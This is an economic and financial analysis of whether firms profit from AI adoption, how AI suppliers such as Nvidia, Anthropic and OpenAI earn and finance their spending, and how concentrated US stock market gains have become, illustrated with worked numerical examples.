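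Survey results also depend on which firms count as AI users. The US Census Bureau's regular survey found 18% of businesses using AI in December 2025, while McKinsey's figure for 2026 is 89%. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in timing, wording, samples and respondents. Firm size is part of the reason. In Britain, about 24% of firms with fewer than ten staff used AI in 2025, compared with 44% of those with 250 or more, according to Coyle and colleagues. When a survey counts every firm equally, those reporting no effect from AI are often firms that don't use it.

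In McKinsey's survey, 56% of the organisations using AI were still experimenting or running pilots, and the other 44% were extending it across the business.

The results also depend on how old the tools were. Yotzov and colleagues asked about three years that began around the launch of ChatGPT, so their average mixes the weak tools of 2023 with the much better ones of 2025. Companies in December 2026 can buy stronger models than any these surveys cover in depth.

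### Gains too small to see in the accounts

A company can gain from AI without being able to see the gain in its profits. For example, a company with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million would save $270,000 a year if AI cut its costs by 0.3%. If its $10 million profit typically rises or falls by $2 million a year because of orders, prices and wages, the saving is less than a seventh of the usual change, and the finance director can't distinguish it from the other causes.

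Averaging over many firms makes the effect easier to detect. With these numbers, researchers would need about 860 adopters and 860 similar non-adopters for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The NANDA team had 52 organisations of all kinds, too few to detect any but very large effects.

If the gains are too small to find in the accounts, that explains why many firms report no gain, but it also means that AI has not yet transformed those firms. A sceptic can therefore reject the claim that AI has already made most adopters much richer, because gains that large would be visible. This argument is weaker against forecasts, since small gains can grow, and even 1.4% over three years would be a sizeable improvement on the weak productivity growth of recent decades.

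### Gains that have not arrived yet

The second explanation is that the gains are delayed. The best-known version is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in a 2021 paper. A broadly useful technology pays off only after firms have retrained staff, reorganised work and built new processes around it. This effort is an investment, but much of it never appears as one in the statistics. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are investing and too high when they later collect the returns. On a graph, it dips and then rises, like a letter J.

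Suppose a company has 100 employees who each bring in $200,000 of sales a year. For one year, ten of them stop serving customers and reorganise the company's data and procedures so that it can use AI. Sales drop from $20 million to $18 million, and sales per employee fall by 10%, although the ten are building something useful. Someone who looked only at that year would call the project a failure. The next year, all 100 return to ordinary work and are 5% more productive than at the start. Sales reach $21 million, and measured productivity rises by almost 17% in a year, far more than AI contributed.

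Wang and Chen cite the economist Paul David's 1990 parallel with the electric dynamo. Factory owners at first used electric motors to drive the shafts and belts they already had. The large gains came decades later, when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* places many British adopters at a similar early stage, when exploring and installing AI costs more than it brings in.

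Profit figures cannot disprove this explanation, because a rise can be taken as evidence that AI works and the lack of one can be blamed on unfinished reorganisation. The dynamo is also a biased example, because people remember it for having succeeded, and a technology that never succeeded would have looked the same in its early years.

Most firms may also not be making the investment that the J-curve requires. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm had added little capital and was mainly paying for subscriptions. The British statistics office, the ONS, found that the share of businesses using AI had almost tripled since late 2023, but that the average number of AI technologies per user had risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6. It inferred that AI had probably not transformed most of these firms. In McKinsey's survey, only a quarter of respondents outside the small group of high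 performers reported a fundamental redesign of work. A firm that has bought some chatbot licences and changed nothing else has made no hidden investment that could pay off later, so it is not at the bottom of a J-curve, though it may gain a lot if it reorganises.

So the J-curve is a plausible explanation only for the minority of adopters that are rebuilding their operations. For the rest, a simpler explanation is that they hardly use AI yet. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

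A long delay also makes a gain less valuable today. At a required return of 8%, a gain of $100 is worth $68 today if it comes in five years and $21 if it comes in twenty. Lu (2026), an adviser at the investment firm KKR, writes in *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* that investors are counting on efficiency gains by 2027, but argues from the history of computing that they will come much later.

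### Gains that go to customers or staff

A tool can be valuable without raising its users' profits, because competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose an accountancy firm charges $220 for a tax return that costs $200 to prepare, and AI cuts that cost to $180. The first firm to use AI earns $40 per return instead of $20. Its rivals then buy the same tool, and the firms undercut one another until the price falls to $200 and each earns $20 again. Customers save $20 per return, and every firm can truthfully report that AI has not raised its profit. But a firm without AI would now earn nothing on each return, so firms must keep paying for AI to make a profit.

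Employees can also keep the gain, through higher pay or easier work. This would fit McKinsey's finding that 80% of people who use AI at work feel more productive, while only 37% of respondents see any effect on profit.

These gains should be measurable, and sceptics can point out that there is little sign of them. If firms passed savings on to customers, the price per sale would fall but the volume of sales per employee would rise. When Yotzov and colleagues asked firms about this volume, 89% reported no change, though some executives may have thought of sales in money. If staff received the gain as pay, wages would rise. According to Yotzov and colleagues, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found close to no effect of AI chatbots on earnings in Denmark up to 2024. The remaining possibility is that employees save time and keep it for themselves. That may be a real benefit, but employers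 have little reason to pay much for it, and people may overestimate how much time they save.

Competition is therefore a weak explanation for the results so far. It may become a better one as AI spreads, because firms can only compete away gains large enough to affect their prices.

### How to tell delay from absence

The claim that gains from AI are delayed can be tested if its supporters say beforehand what should happen and by when. The executives in the four-country survey expect an average gain of 1.4% by about the end of 2028, and the researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year. If the reported gain is still around 0.3% by then, the claim will have failed that test.

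Yotzov and colleagues found that executives predict their own firm's sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately, but AI's effects may be harder to predict. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had.

Comparing firms by when they started would give an answer sooner. If reorganisation takes time and then raises profits, firms that rebuilt their work around AI in 2023 should by now be more profitable than similar firms that did so in 2025, and the gap should grow each year. If AI adds little, the two groups should be about equally profitable. A convincing comparison would use company accounts instead of opinions. It would also include firms that gave up, because leaving them out would make the early starters look more successful than they were.

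The J-curve also predicts that firms that spend the most on training and reorganisation will do worse at first and better later. A firm that spends heavily and never recovers is evidence against it, as is a firm that gains immediately without reorganising.

Continued spending on AI does not by itself show that it is profitable. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more over the next year, and EY's clients did not want to slow down. Firms could be seeing gains that outsiders cannot measure, or they could be afraid of falling behind. Renewals would be stronger evidence once managers have had several years to judge the tools and face pressure to cut costs.

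### Has the share reporting a profit risen since 2025?

The best available comparison, from McKinsey's surveys, shows no rise in the share of respondents who see some effect from AI on operating profit. That share was 37% in 2026, about the same as the year before, and the share of high performers stayed at about 6%. Even with random samples of this size, a difference of about three percentage points between two years could be due to chance, so the surveys may have missed a small rise. A large rise almost certainly did not happen among the kind of people McKinsey surveys.

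The share of organisations using AI hardly changed, from 88% in 2025 to 89% in 2026, so newcomers who have not had time to benefit cannot explain the flat result. The share extending AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%, without a matching rise in the share that profited.

Higher bills may be part of the reason, since a firm that gets more from AI but also pays more for it may end up with the same profit. Michael Chui of McKinsey observes that companies' use of AI has grown faster than the price of each unit of output has fallen. About one respondent in five said that running costs had led their organisation to limit its use of AI.

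The British figures offer some evidence that productivity gains from AI are growing. Firms on the Bank of England's panel reported an average gain of under 0.3% around the end of 2025 and about 0.5% in November 2026. If the Bank calculated both averages in the same way, the estimated gain grew by more than two thirds in under a year, though from a very low base. The increase could reflect larger gains at firms that were already benefiting, a rise in the number of such firms, or both.

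## If most adopters see no profit, are AI suppliers worth less than their price?

AI suppliers may be worth less than their price, but poor results at adopters are weak evidence of that. Those results reduce the value of a supplier's shares only if they lead the supplier to earn less than investors expected, and in late 2026 suppliers' revenue was still growing very fast. It is less clear that revenue can grow fast enough to pay for all the equipment the industry is buying, much of it with borrowed money.

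### From an adopter's results to a supplier's share price

Suppose an insurance company pays $1 million a year for an AI tool and can find no profit from it. Several things have to happen before this hurts the supplier's shareholders:

1. The insurer cancels when its contract comes up for renewal.
2. It cuts its AI budget instead of spending the $1 million on a rival's tool.
3. The supplier's total revenue suffers, because new customers and bigger orders from existing ones do not make up for the loss.
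4. Its profit suffers too, because it cannot cut its costs to match.
5. Investors lower their forecasts of its growth. If they had already expected such cancellations, the share price need not move.

Long contracts alone can delay a supplier's loss of revenue for years. If a third of a supplier's three-year contracts end each year, and half of its customers leave when theirs end, its revenue falls by only a sixth in the first year and takes three years to fall by half. Customers who pay by usage can leave much faster.

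Fixed costs then magnify the loss. A cloud company (one that rents out computing power) might get $100 in revenue from equipment that costs $70 a year to own and run, leaving a profit of $30. If revenue drops by a fifth, to $80, and the costs stay the same, profit falls by two thirds, to $10.

Shareholders can lose money even while revenue rises, if investors expected it to rise faster. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the financial year that starts in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If investors count on that and revenue grows by only 40%, it will be 20% below their forecast, and the shares will probably fall even though 40% growth would be superb for most companies. In a milder case, Amazon's shares fell in October 2026 when worries about its AI spending outweighed growth in its cloud business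 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

### Sales that do not depend on pilots

Many buyers of AI are not looking for a measurable profit. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers bring in about half of its revenue, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Somebody who pays $20 a month for help with essays and recipes will renew if they like the product. OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

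Among businesses, coding tools are the main exception. Landymore credits them with Anthropic's lead among corporate customers. A software company can try such a tool for a month, see whether its programmers get more done and buy more of it, without running anything a survey would call a pilot. The NANDA researchers also found that employees commonly pay for their own chatbots, which brings suppliers revenue even when the employer's official project fails.

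Over several years, the link between adopters' results and suppliers' sales should be stronger. A finance director who has paid for AI tools since 2024 and still cannot point to a gain will struggle to defend them when the company needs to cut spending. Adopters can also keep the tools but pay less for them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was small compared with its $5.4 billion rise in revenue, but competition between suppliers could make such cuts much larger.

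### How a few successes could pay for many failures

Pilots can earn a good return overall even if most of them fail. Suppose companies run 100 pilots at $1 million each. If 95 return nothing and 5 return $30 million each, the pilots bring in $150 million for $100 million spent. They would break even at $20 million per success.

This example shows only what is possible, because nobody has published the distribution of returns needed to tell whether it has happened. The most successful organisations in the NANDA report said they were saving $2 million to $10 million a year. At $1 million per pilot, each would need two to ten years to save $20 million.

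The supplier's future revenue also depends on who ran the pilots. If one company ran all 100, it has made $50 million overall and will probably continue. If 100 companies ran one each, 95 of them have each lost $1 million, and the winners' profits don't offset their losses. If all 95 stopped and the five winners spent the same as before, the supplier's revenue would fall from $100 million to $5 million. The winners would have to spend twenty times as much to keep it at $100 million.

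Anthropic's customers seem to behave a little like this. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic reported "net revenue retention" of about 900% in its filing to sell shares to the public. Companies usually calculate this by taking their customers from a year earlier and dividing what those customers pay now by what they paid then, counting those who have left as zero. A result of 900% means that the group now pays nine times as much.

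This is strong evidence that Anthropic's existing customers, taken together, are not cutting back, but we can infer little from it about how many are satisfied. The result would be 900% if every customer paid nine times as much. It would also be 900% if, out of 100 customers who had spent equal amounts, 95 left and the other five paid 180 times as much.

An AI supplier can prosper while many adopters are disappointed, but it then depends heavily on the few that are not. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 had spent over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, the company's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its sales between January and September 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each.

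### What the suppliers earn

In the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 56 cents for every dollar of sales. Profit and revenue had both roughly doubled in a year. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue. "Hyperscale" customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) paid $60.1 billion of that. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses paid the other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

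Most adopters pay Nvidia only indirectly. They pay a company such as Anthropic, which pays a cloud company, which buys chips. But a cloud company that foresees weaker demand can stop ordering at once, and Nvidia has large supply commitments of its own, which rose to $390 billion from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

The companies that build the leading models are growing faster than Nvidia but do not yet make much profit. OpenAI's revenue has reached $10bn a quarter, but its adjusted losses have widened (Dina, 2026).

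| Company | Revenue, third quarter | Rise on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 20% | $77.5 billion profit | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss | Nolan |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | almost 50% | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) | Dina |

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 a quarter earlier, even on an adjusted basis that leaves out certain costs. Its revenue also rose within the quarter, reaching a rate of about $50 billion a year by the end of September. The comparison with Anthropic somewhat favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

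Anthropic's accounts are harder to read. Its first filing, on 26 October 2026, reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. But $72.4 billion of that loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The shares Anthropic might have to hand over became more valuable as the company's estimated value rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss for the same period was $693 million.

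Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It returned to a loss in the third, mainly because it had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs far more than renting under long-term contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is already profitable. He says its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. This is good evidence that Anthropic can pay its bills, but weaker evidence of profit, because the cash figure leaves out the shares that Anthropic gives its staff, which dilute other shareholders' stakes. Anthropic also told investors to expect further losses.

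Investors paid a high price for Anthropic's growth. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and on 19 November they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales were $68 billion, so buyers at the opening price paid about $30 for each dollar of yearly revenue. They must have expected sales to grow for years and margins to widen.

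The large cloud companies have profitable businesses to fall back on. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon reported an operating profit of $12.5 billion on cloud revenue of $35.6 billion, and Google reported $5.3 billion on $17.7 billion. Both also sell a lot of computing unrelated to AI. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), their results for the third quarter of 2026, along with Microsoft's, showed strong demand for AI and "monstrous" spending on it.

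### Can sales pay for the equipment?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, up from about $411 billion in 2025. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

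To see what such spending requires, take $700 billion of equipment that lasts five years, and suppose its owners want a return of 10% a year. The cash they need each year follows from the formula for a loan that a borrower repays in equal instalments:

C = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here I is the cost of the equipment, r the required return and n its life in years. The answer is about $185 billion a year. Revenue has to be higher, because data centres also need electricity and staff. If half of each dollar of revenue is left after such costs, the owners need about $370 billion of revenue a year. The assumed life of the equipment makes a large difference:

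| Life of the equipment | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $281 billion | $563 billion |
| 5 years | $185 billion | $369 billion |
| 8 years | $131 billion | $262 billion |

The required return matters less. Raising it from 10% to 12% increases the revenue needed over five years from $369 billion to $388 billion.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales were running at a combined $118 billion a year in the third quarter, less than a third of $370 billion. Other revenue comes from cloud companies renting computing to thousands of other businesses, from Microsoft's and Google's own AI products, and from Meta's use of AI to sell advertising. But adding the cloud companies' income from OpenAI and Anthropic to the total would count the same money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $1 and Anthropic pays 60 cents of it to Amazon, only $1 of new money has come in.

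The sum also covers only one year's purchases. If the companies spend $700 billion every year, by the fifth year they will own five years' worth of equipment and need about $1.85 trillion of revenue a year. Spending may well rise further. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which yearly AI capital spending grows from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

Other assumptions make the target easier to reach. Some of the $700 billion is spent on buildings and power connections, which last much longer than chips. If 40% of it went on assets with a 20-year life and the rest on equipment with a five-year life, the revenue needed would fall from $369 billion to about $287 billion. Sales are also rising quickly, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times its level a year earlier. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales tripled again, they would total about $354 billion a year.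 Only part of that would reach the owners of the equipment.

So the spending could pay off, but only if sales keep growing at a rate that few industries have sustained for long. Consumers and programmers have produced much of the growth so far, and sales seem unlikely to reach trillions of dollars a year unless ordinary companies find uses for AI that are worth paying for.

### How long does an AI chip last?

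In its accounts, a company spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it, and the yearly cost is called depreciation. Spreading $700 billion evenly over five years gives $140 billion a year. Over eight years it gives $87.5 billion, so the longer assumption raises reported profit by $52.5 billion a year without bringing in any cash.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the fund manager who had bet against Nvidia, accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming long lifetimes for their equipment. He argued that Nvidia's new chips arrive so quickly that companies should not be lengthening the period over which they write off the old ones. The companies disagreed about the right period. At the start of 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta lengthened its own to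 five and a half.

Most chips can run for longer than two or three years, so the argument is about how much they can earn. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour when new and costs 40 cents an hour to run. If better chips push its rent down to $1, the owner will keep it switched on, because it still earns 60 cents an hour after running costs. But an owner who counted on earning the original $1.60 for six years may never recover the purchase price. Both sides can therefore be partly right, because old chips can stay in use for years and still be poor investments.

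Computing was scarce in 2026, which favoured the owners of chips. Anthropic paid a large premium for $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it probably would not have done if plenty of idle chips had been available to rent. Scarcity keeps old chips valuable, but it might not last. The purchases of 2026 will add a huge amount of capacity, and rents could fall sharply if demand grows more slowly than supply. Rents for four- and five-year-old chips would be better evidence of how long chips keep their value than any company's accounting policy.

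Long-lived chips would benefit the cloud companies that own them but hurt Nvidia, because those companies could put off buying replacements.

### Suppliers that fund their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives or lends money to a customer, who uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, and the start-up spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and, before tax and other costs, $7.5 billion of profit. It also owns part of the start-up. But nobody outside the arrangement has paid for anything, and the chip maker has $2.5 billion less cash than before. If investors mistake the sale for lasting demand and value the chip maker at 20 times its profit, they will add $150 billion to its market capitalisation.

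The chip maker has made a good investment if the start-up finds customers of its own, but otherwise the chip maker loses its stake and its customer at the same time.

Amazon and Anthropic have this kind of relationship. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and also sells it computing, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares in its accounts by about $50.5 billion, according to Amazon's quarterly filing, quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon said it did so because investors had paid more for Anthropic's shares in recent funding rounds. Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic thus made Amazon look richer before Anthropic had paid most of the money it had promised.

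OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft raise a similar concern. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is both its largest supplier of computing and one of its largest shareholders. Investors had to cover the costs that OpenAI's revenue did not, and some of their money became Microsoft's revenue.

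The usual reply is that much of the demand comes from outside customers, and there is good evidence of this for Anthropic. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so its customers, rather than Amazon or other investors, were in effect paying for its computing. It also still had most of the money it had raised, which it would not have had if it had depended on circular financing. Nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, but the buyers there are other businesses, so the money still comes from outside.

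This reply has limits, because some outside customers are AI start-ups that pay with their investors' money and would buy less if funding dried up. It also applies better to Anthropic's past bills than to its future ones. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

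Rijo describes the $895.4 billion as spending over the next two decades. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current annual revenue of $68 billion. But the payments are unlikely to be even, and Anthropic has other costs. The cloud companies are relying on such promises to build data centres, and they would be left with the buildings and the debts if a customer this large could not pay.

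### The Bank of England's findings on AI debt

For years the largest technology companies paid for their data centres mainly out of profits, but they are now borrowing heavily as well. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It estimated that the largest cloud and internet companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Chip makers and data-centre operators are borrowing too, and together the industry is raising more than the British government.

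Some borrowing is harder to count than bonds. A technology company can lease chips or a data centre from a separate company set up to borrow the money and buy or build them. The loan belongs to the separate company, so it doesn't appear as debt in the technology company's accounts, even though the technology company has promised to pay the rent and may have guaranteed the loan. For example, Anthropic was reportedly arranging a chip lease of this kind worth about $36 billion in mid-2026, according to Augment. The Bank put the total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the largest cloud and internet companies at more than $4 trillion, and warned that such arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies can meet their obligations.

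Debt makes the timing of adopters' profits more important. A cloud company that paid for its equipment out of past profits can wait while adopters reorganise their work, but one that borrowed has to pay interest in the meantime and may have to refinance when lenders are nervous. The Bank warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. It also expected AI companies to need even more finance in 2027, from a wider range of lenders.

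These findings concern fragility rather than overvaluation. The Bank also reported that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had remained resilient. The companies in the Nasdaq composite had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week in November, but prices then partly recovered. Hedge funds had amplified recent market moves as they reduced their borrowing, but the Bank found little effect on other markets. It warned that in a more severe fall, investors might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cover their losses.

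## How concentrated are stock market gains, and is that unusual?

A stock index can be concentrated in value, meaning that its largest firms make up a large share of its market capitalisation on a given day, or in returns, meaning that a few firms produced a large share of its gain over some period. Both kinds of concentration are high in the United States. The ten largest firms make up about 40% of the index's value, which is extreme by the standards of the past century, and AI-related firms have produced most of its gains since late 2022. But a few firms have always produced most of the market's long-run gains, and most other large national markets are more concentrated than the American one.

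### How much of the index the largest firms hold

In May 2026 the ten largest firms made up 41% of the index, according to Fortune (2026). *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) put their share at a record 43% in July, and *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) put it at almost 40% in September. Share prices moved a lot that summer, but some of the difference may come from how companies are counted. Some indexes list Alphabet as two companies because it has two kinds of shares. *Stock Market Concentration* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2024) found that treating it as one added 0.7 percentage points to the top ten's share of a global index. All three figures for 2026 are far above the top ten's 17% share in 2015.

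Counting AI firms instead of large firms gives a higher figure. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) calculated that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the index in October 2026. The figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because it depends on which companies count as AI-related.

Bianco took the list from *The Blob* (Cembalest, 2025), a report by a strategist at JP Morgan Asset Management. Cembalest relied on two research teams that had analysed earnings transcripts, which record what executives tell investors about their company's results. The list has 29 "direct AI" firms, eight electricity companies and four firms that supply equipment such as cooling systems.

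Many of the 41 are only partly AI businesses. The "direct" group includes Nvidia, but also Uber, Apple, which mostly sells phones and computers, and Tesla, which mostly sells cars. The electricity companies supply homes and factories as well as data centres. Bianco's calculation counts the whole value of each firm, so 48.68% is far more than the share of the index that depends on AI sales. Ren and Reinicke (2026), in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*, use a narrower list of Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Meta, which made up almost 30% of the index in January 2026.

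The official technology sector isn't a good substitute for such lists because it leaves out Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which index providers classify under communications and consumer goods. Even without them, the sector's share of the index in June 2026 was well above its dotcom bubble level, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (2026).

### How a firm "drives" an index

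A firm's contribution to an index's gain is its weight at the start multiplied by its own return. Dividing this by the index's return gives the share of the gain that the firm "drove":

S = w × r / R

Here w is the firm's starting weight in the index, r is its return and R is the return of the index. A firm that starts at 8% of the index and rises by 50% adds 4 percentage points to the index's return. If the index gained 10%, the firm accounted for 40% of the gain. The other firms still rose by about 6.5% on average, because they made up 92% of the index and supplied the remaining 6 points.

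The result depends heavily on how the rest of the market did. In each row below, the same firm with the same 8% weight rises by the same 50%:

| Gain of the index | Share that the firm "drove" | Average return of the other firms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 400% | −3.3% |

In the last row, the firm added 4 points to the index and the other firms took off 3, so the index gained only 1. A journalist could correctly write that one firm produced 400% of the market's gain, but the figure is so high mainly because the index barely moved.

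Large companies account for a large part of the market's gain even when every stock rises by the same percentage, so a group's share of the gain is informative only when compared with its share of the market's value at the start.

### Where the 75% figure comes from

Cembalest estimated that AI-related shares produced 75% of the index's returns between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and September 2025. The 29 direct AI firms account for all of that 75%. The electricity companies and the equipment companies, as groups, each added just under 1%, and the rest of the index produced 23%.

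Shares in the 29 direct AI firms rose by 181% over the period, while those of companies outside the list rose by 25%. For the 29 firms to have produced 75% of the index's gain at these rates, they must have made up roughly 31% of the index at the start. Their share of the gain was therefore nearly two and a half times their initial share of the index. Without the AI firms, the market would have risen much more slowly, but still by about 8% a year before dividends, which is a respectable return.

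Choosing the firms after their returns are known tends to inflate such figures. Suppose an index has 100 firms of equal size and, purely by chance, 10 of them triple in price over three years, 40 rise by half and 50 do not change. The index gains 40%, and the ten best firms account for half of that gain. Ten firms picked at random beforehand would have accounted for 10% of the gain on average. Anyone who looks for a trait the ten winners share will probably find one, and can then report that firms of this kind produced half of the market's gain.

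Cembalest drew up the list nearly three years into the boom, so it has this problem to some extent. A company whose shares had soared because of AI was likely to talk about AI in its earnings calls. But Cembalest did not simply pick winners, since the list includes Intel, whose profits and market capitalisation had both fallen since ChatGPT's launch.

Returns since September 2025 are a fairer test, because the list already existed. In the first five months of 2026, the index rose by 8.9%, and AI-related firms contributed 7.6 percentage points, according to Bianco's figures in MoneyShow (2026). These firms made up around half of the index but produced 85% of the gain. Hindsight cannot explain this result if Bianco kept to the original list, although five months is a short period.

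AI's measured share of stock market gains can still vary a great deal depending on which companies are counted. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* cites a basket of 48 large companies that benefit from AI spending, which accounted for 42% of market returns over a recent period. The basket covers chips, hardware, machinery, metals and utilities, but seems to leave out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which do much of the spending. Seven AI-oriented firms produced over half of the index's gain in 2025, according to RBC Wealth Management figures in Econofact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026). Econofact accepts that AI shares have been a key driver of gains but warns that their exact contribution is hard to measure.

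AI firms' shares do not all rise together. Cembalest (2026) reported in *Rear Window* that the index had gained about 12% for the year by the end of August 2026, though the largest cloud companies had done worse than the rest of the market. These companies no longer led the index's gains, but they still made up a large part of it.

### A century of winners and losers

The best evidence on whether concentrated returns are normal comes from *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, by the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder (2026). It covers all 29,754 common stocks in the main database of US share prices from January 1926 to December 2025. These stocks belonged to 29,081 firms, since some firms have more than one kind of share.

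Bessembinder measures each firm's "shareholder wealth creation" in dollars. This is how much richer the firm's shareholders ended up than if they had put the same money in one-month US Treasury bills, which are very safe short-term loans to the government. Suppose shareholders have $100 million in a firm in a year when bills pay 3%. If their shares and dividends are worth $110 million at the end of the year, the firm has created $7 million of wealth. If they are worth $101 million, it has destroyed $2 million, even though the shareholders made a $1 million profit.

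By this measure, US firms created a net $91 trillion over the century, and 46 of them account for half of it. Two firms account for 10%, eight for a quarter and 208 for three quarters, according to the financial journalist Robin Powell. Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together created 21.4% of the total.

The median stock lost 6.9% over its whole time on the market, even with dividends reinvested, while the average return was more than 30,000%. Only 48% of stocks made any money for someone who held them throughout, 41% beat Treasury bills and 28% beat the market.

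The study's most quoted result is that 1,082 firms, or 3.7% of the total, created all of the net wealth. Another 37% of firms also created wealth, $10.7 trillion between them, but the remaining 59% destroyed the same amount, so the two groups cancel out. If we leave out the losses, the total wealth created is about $101.6 trillion, and the top 46 firms' share is about 45%, compared with half of the net wealth.

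Other markets show much the same pattern. An earlier Bessembinder study of more than 64,000 stocks worldwide found that 2.4% of firms created all the net wealth between 1991 and 2020, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*. In Britain the figure was 3% between 1975 and 2024, according to University of Strathclyde's *Stock market wealth is becoming more concentrated than ever* (2026). Some academics object that comparing shares with Treasury bills overstates the number of failures. A different benchmark would change the percentages, but only a very different one would make the gains look evenly spread.

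### Why compounding produces a few big winners

Returns this uneven can arise even if investors price every share correctly. A share can lose at most 100% of its value, while its possible gain has no limit, and compounding makes returns more uneven over time. In Bessembinder's example, a share rises or falls by 10% each year with equal chances. Of the four equally likely outcomes after two years, one is a 21% gain, two are 1% losses and one is a 19% loss. The average return is zero, even though three of the four outcomes are losses.

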